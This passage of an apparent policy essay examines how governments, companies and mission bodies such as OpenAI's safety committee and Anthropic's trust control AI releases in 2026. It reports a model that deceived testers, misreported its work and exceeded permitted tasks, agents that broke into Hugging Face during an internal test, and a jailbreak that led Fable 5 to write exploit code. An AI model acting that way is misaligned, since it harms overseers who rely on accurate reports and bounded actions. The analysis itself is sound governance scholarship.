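The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in recent weeks to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The article relied on anonymous sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request, as Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

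The *Financial Times* also reported the request. Its sources said that unpublished results from both companies had prompted the government's warning, and that people were confusing these results with the lattice papers, which were a minor matter. Two sources said the discoveries had not broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Cornelißen's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026) summarises both newspapers' reports and adds that OpenAI had apparently already closed off its cryptography research from the rest of the company. The NSA had reportedly spent months using AI to test encryption standards and was keeping the results secret.

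The best public evidence that the secret findings are real came from Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and sound, and that it affected other algorithms in use today, though he saw no immediate danger. Cornelißen calls this the first confirmation from an authority outside the United States. The confirmation is not fully independent, because the centre is part of GCHQ, which also breaks codes and works closely with the NSA.

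The French journalist Lausson (2026), in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin*, suggests in his headline that the agency objected to the companies going too far without it. The reported terms allow that reading because they would slow the companies' research but also let the NSA follow whatever research continued. The NSA's terms are a request, which researchers can ignore, as they could under Inman's voluntary system. But a request may be harder to refuse when it comes from an agency that belongs to a large government customer.

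### Time to repair, and who can check

Temporary secrecy can prevent a great deal of harm. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that directs internet users to the right websites. He privately told the main software makers, who prepared fixes in secret and released them together that July. Other people worked out and published the details about two weeks later, but by then many operators had installed the fixes.

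Replacing an encryption method takes much longer than installing a software update, because some equipment has the method built in for life. Cloudflare has moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to the end of 2027, and a presidential order gives federal agencies deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for different parts of their most important systems. If someone published a practical attack now, criminals could start using it years before everyone had a replacement. This argument for secrecy is much stronger than Inman's, because the threatened users include the public and secrecy would give them time to protect themselves.

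The NSA's behaviour also supports a charitable interpretation. If the agency had wanted only to exploit the discoveries, it would have said nothing. Its warning pushes organisations, including foreign ones, towards encryption that the NSA may find harder to read. The warning also resembles the first recommendation on the bird flu papers, which was to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods.

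Attackers can learn from this kind of warning that there is something to find, and they may learn where to look from the NSA's list of methods to remove. According to Cornelißen, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspected 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of algorithms, though the later reports neither confirmed nor ruled this out. Ordinary users still do not know which of their systems to fix first. Later upgrades cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, so every month in which people unknowingly use a weak method adds to what the adversary may eventually read.

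A pause at two companies would not stop other researchers or foreign governments, who might find the weakness before the replacement work is finished.

The most serious objection is that outsiders have to trust an agency with its own reasons for secrecy. The NSA has damaged that trust before. It promoted a method of generating random numbers that became part of a federal standard in 2006. Cryptographers soon warned that its designer might be able to predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the agency had planted this weakness, and the government's standards body withdrew the method the next year.

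Someone could check the secret findings without publishing them. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers saw them in advance, and a similar group with security clearances could examine the secret findings. It could check whether each weakness is real, whether the repair is on schedule and whether anyone is using the weakness in the meantime. The group would pass the four tests of independence only if the NSA could not choose its members, set its budget or limit what it saw, and if the group had the power to end the secrecy when repair no longer justified it.

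## Nonprofit and mission-controlled operators

A research charity that sells nothing shows how a mission shapes release decisions when profit plays little part. Unlike an intelligence agency, it has no use of its own for the capabilities it judges, and unlike a company, it has no customers for them.

### Charities with nothing to sell

Target Malaria, a nonprofit research consortium led from Imperial College London, wants to reduce the number of malaria-carrying mosquitoes in Africa. It eventually plans to use a *gene drive*, a genetic change that nearly all of a mosquito's offspring inherit, so that it spreads through a wild population without further releases. A gene drive would be very hard to recall, so the consortium planned to release mosquitoes in three stages: first sterile males, then males whose offspring are mostly male but whose modification dies out over time, and only then mosquitoes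 with a gene drive. Each stage needs new approval from the national regulator.

Target Malaria carried out its first release in Burkina Faso in 2019 and began the second stage there on 11 August 2025 with the regulator's permission. Eleven days later the country's military government suspended the whole project, sealed its insect facilities and ordered its samples destroyed, with little public explanation. Local campaigners had opposed the releases as risky. Target Malaria said it had followed national law.

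The stages worked as intended, since nothing that could spread by itself was in the wild when the government stopped the work. It is hard to judge whether the suspension was a wrongful withholding. Malaria kills thousands of people in Burkina Faso every year, but a gene drive was still years away, and the government gave few reasons for outsiders to assess.

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, published the weights of Evo 2, which it could do without anyone's permission. Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA from across the living world, and it can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. Arc had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, and its own tests suggested that the model performed poorly on human viruses as a result. Outside researchers later found that this protection was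 only partial, because some relevant knowledge seemed to remain in the model and further training could restore some of what was missing.

Arc had no shareholders pressing it to publish, but it was committed to open science. After it published the weights, it could not enforce its precaution. A company selling hosted access to the same model could at least have monitored for misuse.

### OpenAI's first nonprofit board

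OpenAI was a pure nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers had built and published their own copy of the largest version.

In March 2019, between the first and second stages of that release, OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, to raise money for computing power. The next year it sold access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API and kept the weights private. Restricting access to the model now brought in money, as Commey's analysis would lead us to expect.

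The board of OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

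The government can replace the operator of Los Alamos because the staff and buildings stay where they are. OpenAI's board had full legal control of the organisation, but the staff were ready to leave with their chief executive and could have been gone within days. The computers they used belonged to Microsoft.

OpenAI's board did not dismiss Sam Altman to stop a release. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the removed directors, has since said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would mean that the directors had no chance to approve or refuse it.

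### What the safety committee can stop

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of its commercial arm. Critics including former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in those states, to intervene. In an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, they argued that the plan was illegal and would remove important safeguards. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its proposal to end the nonprofit's control, and in October it completed a different restructuring.

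The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, which became a *public benefit corporation*. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change, on several conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
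- The Foundation appoints the company's directors.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend the board's meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

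OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than most overseers of dangerous technology. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, by contrast, has never had the power to halt the activities it oversees.

However, the explicit power to halt covers releases and does not clearly extend to internal deployment, where some of OpenAI's worst incidents have begun. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test.

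Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, though the board can reverse the decision. The committee will therefore usually see a decision after management has made it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the advisory group.

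The committee only partly meets the four tests of independence. It can stop a release, and its chair has access to the company's board. But its members come from the Foundation's board, and most of that board initially also sat on the company's board. The Foundation also has a financial stake in the company. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it will receive more if the company's value rises far enough. The Foundation can't pay this money to its directors, but a cautious decision could reduce the money it has for curing diseases.

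### Who tells the committee?

The committee depends on OpenAI's staff for most of its information, and in 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that these teams now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that release cycles had become much shorter and that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. Safety staff may well have more influence when they work closely with the people building a model, but they also end up working under managers whose projects they check, as Marshall's safety staff did before the *Challenger* launch.

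The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

In a later dispute, three safety and alignment researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to the committee, among others, because it is responsible for overseeing safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that abrupt dismissals and unclear rules had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The letter gives only their side, and they acknowledge that other accounts were circulating. But if they are right that staff are afraid to speak, the committee could lose its best source of warnings even if its formal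 powers stay the same.

The committee has gained expertise. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026. Christiano joined the nonprofit's board a few weeks before the deadline for adding a second director from outside the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Having said this publicly at the start, he is unlikely to be a passive overseer, though he is one member of a committee.

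### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. The body responsible for its mission is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. The trust has a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies must file before selling shares to the public in the United States.

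The trust has no direct say over releases. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the filing states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the trustees objected to a release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with directors willing to overrule management. This could work in a dispute lasting months, but it may be too slow to stop a release, because a developer can publish a model in an afternoon.

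Even the trust's majority on the board has been fragile. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that, as of early October 2026, the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant since a director resigned in May. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors. The other three included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the board split three to three, the chief executive would normally cast the deciding vote. The trust had gained its fourth director in April, so its majority had lasted only weeks.

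Other limits are harder to assess. Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But as of that October, neither the trust's founding agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors it can choose was public. When Anthropic first described the trust, it called it an experiment and said it had a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change it. Loops could not find this override in the company's public charter and presumed it was in the unpublished trust agreement.

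| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mission body | The Foundation, acting on safety through a committee | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who chooses its members | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees, in consultation with the company |
| Power over a release | Can halt it directly | None directly, but can replace a majority of directors |
| Financial interest in the company | The Foundation owns a large stake | The trustees own none |
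| Public officials who negotiated conditions | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None comparable |

### A promise to pause, withdrawn

A mission body has an easier job if the company has already set a rule for it to enforce. Anthropic set such a rule in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. A new version, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic would now consider delaying only in narrower circumstances, including having a significant lead over its competitors.

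Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. The two developers in the worked example reason the same way, and each releases because it expects the other to. The argument may be correct, but almost any company in a race could make it at any time, and under it nobody is obliged to stop first.

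The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the stricter controls on internal deployment are among the industry recommendations, including usage rules that would bind employees up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself committed to outside audits and to keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work.

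Under earlier versions of the policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trustees did not publicly object to losing the pause.

The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and its reviewers complained that companies were changing their standards. Google DeepMind and Meta have no controlling mission body, so having one does not seem to have made much difference to whether a company kept its promise.

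Seven outside experts awarded the institute's grades, which allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of company. Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C minus and Meta a D plus. But companies score higher in this category for having legal structures such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so the comparison is partly circular. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C plus for how well they assess the risks of their models.

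### Holding back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its decision on Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50. The company gave access through Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

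The available evidence suggests that management decided to restrict Mythos. Anthropic's scaling policy has long given release decisions to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who inform the board and the trust. The company's public account of the Mythos decision does not mention a vote by the board or the trust. On the day of the announcement, directors chosen by the trust held only half of the filled board seats. The scaling policy did not require the restriction, as Anthropic said.

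Anthropic chose to limit access voluntarily, and lost some sales by doing so. But partners could still pay for access once their credits ran out, and the announcement drew enormous attention to what Anthropic could build. A model this large is also expensive to run, so limiting the number of customers may have been convenient. The safety reasons may still have been sincere, but the decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution were expensive.

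Restricting the model also gave Anthropic the power to choose whose software would be checked first. A hospital or a small country's government that wanted the same protection had no public body to appeal to.

In June the company released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the general public. The US government ordered its suspension within days.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to include in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first.

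In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and getting it to persist when a task gets difficult. The new model persisted better than earlier ones.

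Management again gave the public explanation. Jain reports to Glaese, and neither the statement nor the news reports attribute the decision to the Safety and Security Committee or the Foundation's board. The committee may have reviewed the decision or asked for it, but OpenAI has not said so.

The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came at a bad time for OpenAI. Its annual conference for software developers was the next day, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026) gives the company credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* and doubts the cynical explanation that it wanted publicity, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

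Mission and profit conflicted less sharply here than they could have. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so an ordinary software company might also have delayed the product. A model that served paying customers perfectly and endangered only other people would be a much harder test.

The decision also affected the product more than the underlying technology. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model to develop later versions of GPT-6, so the cancelled launch will do little to reassure people who worry mainly about internal deployment.

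### The veto nobody has seen

No mission body at either company is publicly known to have overruled management on a release. The closest case is Altman's dismissal, but that dispute was not over a particular model. As far as outsiders can tell, executives made both of the major refusals in 2026 and could have decided otherwise.

There are at least three possible reasons the overseers have not intervened. Management may be careful enough that they have had no need to. Management may also withhold or modify models because it expects the overseers to object, in which case their veto power affects decisions without being used. Or the overseers may be too deferential, too slow or too poorly informed to refuse anything. The public record would look the same in all three cases.

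Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's committee has used its veto. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had taken certain safety measures. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Confidentiality may be justified, since disclosing a refusal could reveal a dangerous capability or a weakness in the safeguards. But when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety objected to the 2006 shuttle launch, they did so on the record, and the public could see that the administrator had overruled them.

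### Selling shares in a mission

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a sale of shares to the public, and published the full filing on 26 October. Reuters expected the sale to value the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The structure gives public investors little control. The trust will elect most of the directors. The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC, will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Buyers of ordinary shares will together have the other 49.9%. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which covers the revised prospectus.

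This protects management from investors who want faster releases. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic also warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at investors' expense, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

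But the founders include the managers whom the trust is supposed to oversee. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that founders and employees could together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The membership of the board's safety and risk committee lends this view some support. As of October its two members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though both know how to run large organisations and Narasimhan's industry has long experience of proving its products safe.

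Financial commitments can also create pressure to release. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic owed around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. If revenue stopped growing, the payments would take between two-thirds and nearly all of it. Even a trustee who owns no shares would have to consider whether the company could afford a long pause.

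In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

OpenAI has also considered going public. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that the company might file in the second half of 2026, at a value of up to $1 trillion. A higher share price would make the OpenAI Foundation richer, but its charitable work would then lose more money from any decision that lowered the price.

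### Who can enforce the mission?

Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, so selling shares to the public would let many more investors bring such a case. Other people the company might harm, such as patients at a hospital that lost its computers to an attack, would still be unable to sue on these grounds.

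The best-known lawsuit over OpenAI's mission came from Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped fund the nonprofit and now owns a rival AI company. He sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning itself into a business. OpenAI replied that he had known about and supported plans for a commercial arm and was trying to slow down a competitor. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The case concerned promises to a donor and the use of charitable assets, so even a ruling for Musk would not have addressed the safety of any model.

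The attorneys general are a more promising forum. They represent the public, they obtained changes to OpenAI's structure before it was final, and they can go to court if the company breaks its commitments. But their offices were not designed to evaluate AI models, and they would probably learn of a dangerous release only when everyone else did. No public official has negotiated similar conditions with Anthropic.

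Critics argue that good internal rules would not solve this problem. Jackson calls it negligent and naive to let any private company decide whether its own model is safe enough for the public, and wants governments to assess models and make that decision. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the three leading developers have each gone back on or worked around their own safety commitments, with no external standard to stop them. Jackson and ARI have long favoured regulation, but the withdrawn promise to pause supports their point.

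In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies Bovens's definition of accountability to existing arrangements for governing AI. Rost judges that the FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI fully meets this definition, because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, takes questions from advisory committees and Congress, and can withdraw a device from the market.

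The two AI companies do much worse on release decisions, although both publish a good deal about their models. OpenAI's committee can demand a justification and halt a release, but it belongs to the organisation it oversees and keeps its proceedings secret. Anthropic's trustees can impose consequences on directors, but nobody outside the company elects the trustees or can remove them for being too permissive. Members of the public who disagree with either body can only complain, stop buying the company's products or ask for a new law.

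The companies mainly answer that their structures exist to serve the public and to keep commercial pressure from deciding everything. OpenAI points to the Foundation's control and to its legal duty to put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety questions. Anthropic says its trust balances the interests of investors and of people affected by the company's conduct with the company's public purpose, though it declined to comment when Reuters asked about the structure in its filing. Both companies have published proposals for federal legislation, which amounts to admitting that self-government is not enough. ARI replies that no proposal so far, including the companies' own, would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

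In his statement, Christiano says he wants the world to judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That is a fairer standard than trust in anyone's intentions, including his own. His committee could help by publishing a short notice after each major release, stating whether it had reviewed the model beforehand and whether management had accepted its conditions. It could keep technical details secret and still tell the public when it had said no.

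## Government control of AI releases in 2026

No U.S. federal law requires an AI company to get permission before releasing a model. Yet in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a government request led OpenAI to postpone the general release of one of its own. Officials relied on testing agreements, an executive order, an export-control letter and private persuasion, and added a set of voluntary promises in the autumn.

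Bovens's definition of accountability suggests four questions about each step: who has to explain the decision, who can question them, what standard applies, and what can happen if the explanation is poor.

### Testing by agreement

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

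By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says that developers often provide a version with weakened safeguards or none. Testers can then see what an attacker might get from the model if its protections failed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

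This is good access, but it depends on the developers' consent. A developer that dislikes a result can release the model anyway, since the agreements are meant only to lead to "voluntary product improvements". The announcement does not commit CAISI to publishing its findings, so the public might never learn that a company had ignored a warning. CAISI is also the industry's main government contact for testing, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

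### An executive order without a licence

President Trump was due to sign a broader order on AI security on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

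1. The government develops classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director, whose agency has its own uses for such models, consults other officials and decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model.
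4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the text, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The government therefore sees the model before the companies that are supposed to use it to fix their software. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. But the section leaves intact any powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

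Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not rely on the order in court, nor could a hospital that wanted to be a trusted partner.

### The letter about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners the same day. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

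The cause was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Sacks and unnamed officials. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic showed that the model's safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls.

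Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official gave Axios a somewhat different reason. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. A better safeguard would have addressed Sacks's complaint without giving the government more time to protect those systems.

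Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood what Amazon had found. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix its flaws, which were minor and already known.

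Anthropic's argument depends on the difference between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic believes that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models over them would therefore stop nearly all new releases. Its statement does not mention the earlier request to fix or withdraw the model.

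Two weeks later, Anthropic published test results that support its view. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If the results are right, the order withheld very little from foreign attackers, who already had what Commey would call a substitute.

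However, Anthropic ran those tests and had much to gain from the result. The government could also reply that it was worried about what people might find next with the same method, and that nobody could rule this out in an afternoon. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious this jailbreak was, but it doesn't settle whether a short suspension was reasonable while officials checked.

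### What law did the letter use?

The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the export regulations, which cover information and software as well as goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

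Nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Rozenshtein finds the legal argument plausible but open to challenge, because Fable 5's weights stay on the provider's servers when a customer uses it, and the government has not traditionally treated the remote use of American software as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

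If Rozenshtein has identified the right law, Anthropic would also have had trouble challenging the decision. The export-control statute exempts the department from most of the usual rules on judicial review of federal agencies, but a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

### The terms of return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also worked closely with the government while training a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

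On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He might have meant the new classifier, but the word is too broad to tell.

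The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, warn quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for official research. It was already doing some of this. But early access was voluntary under the order of 2 June, and Anthropic promised more of it later that month while two of its products were under government control.

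Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rating would depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A scale written by the companies has obvious problems, but in June it would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about, rather than only whether they trusted each other.

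### A request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still under controls, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

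A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. Officials had already previewed the model, and Lutnick told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

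It is unclear how voluntary this was. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Both could be true, since a company may cooperate willingly at first and later find that refusing has become much riskier.

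The delay lasted less than two weeks, so it probably did little harm even if the model was safe. But it blurred responsibility, because OpenAI could say the government had asked for the restriction and the government could say OpenAI had chosen it. Bovens's problem of many hands usually arises inside one organisation, but here a company and two government offices shared the decision.

### A framework that few people have read

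The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed its voluntary framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it told a few technology companies that it did not plan to publish the document.

The Next Web reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

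Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state of the art". Leaving out open models is an odd choice for a system meant to catch dangers before release, because nobody can withdraw published weights, whereas the government got Fable 5, a hosted model, withdrawn within hours. The exclusion may have practical reasons, since some of the strongest open models are Chinese and no American framework could delay them.

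Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme less likely to work. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies that haven't been briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Neither the government nor participating companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one happened, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman mentioned it, calling the process productive.

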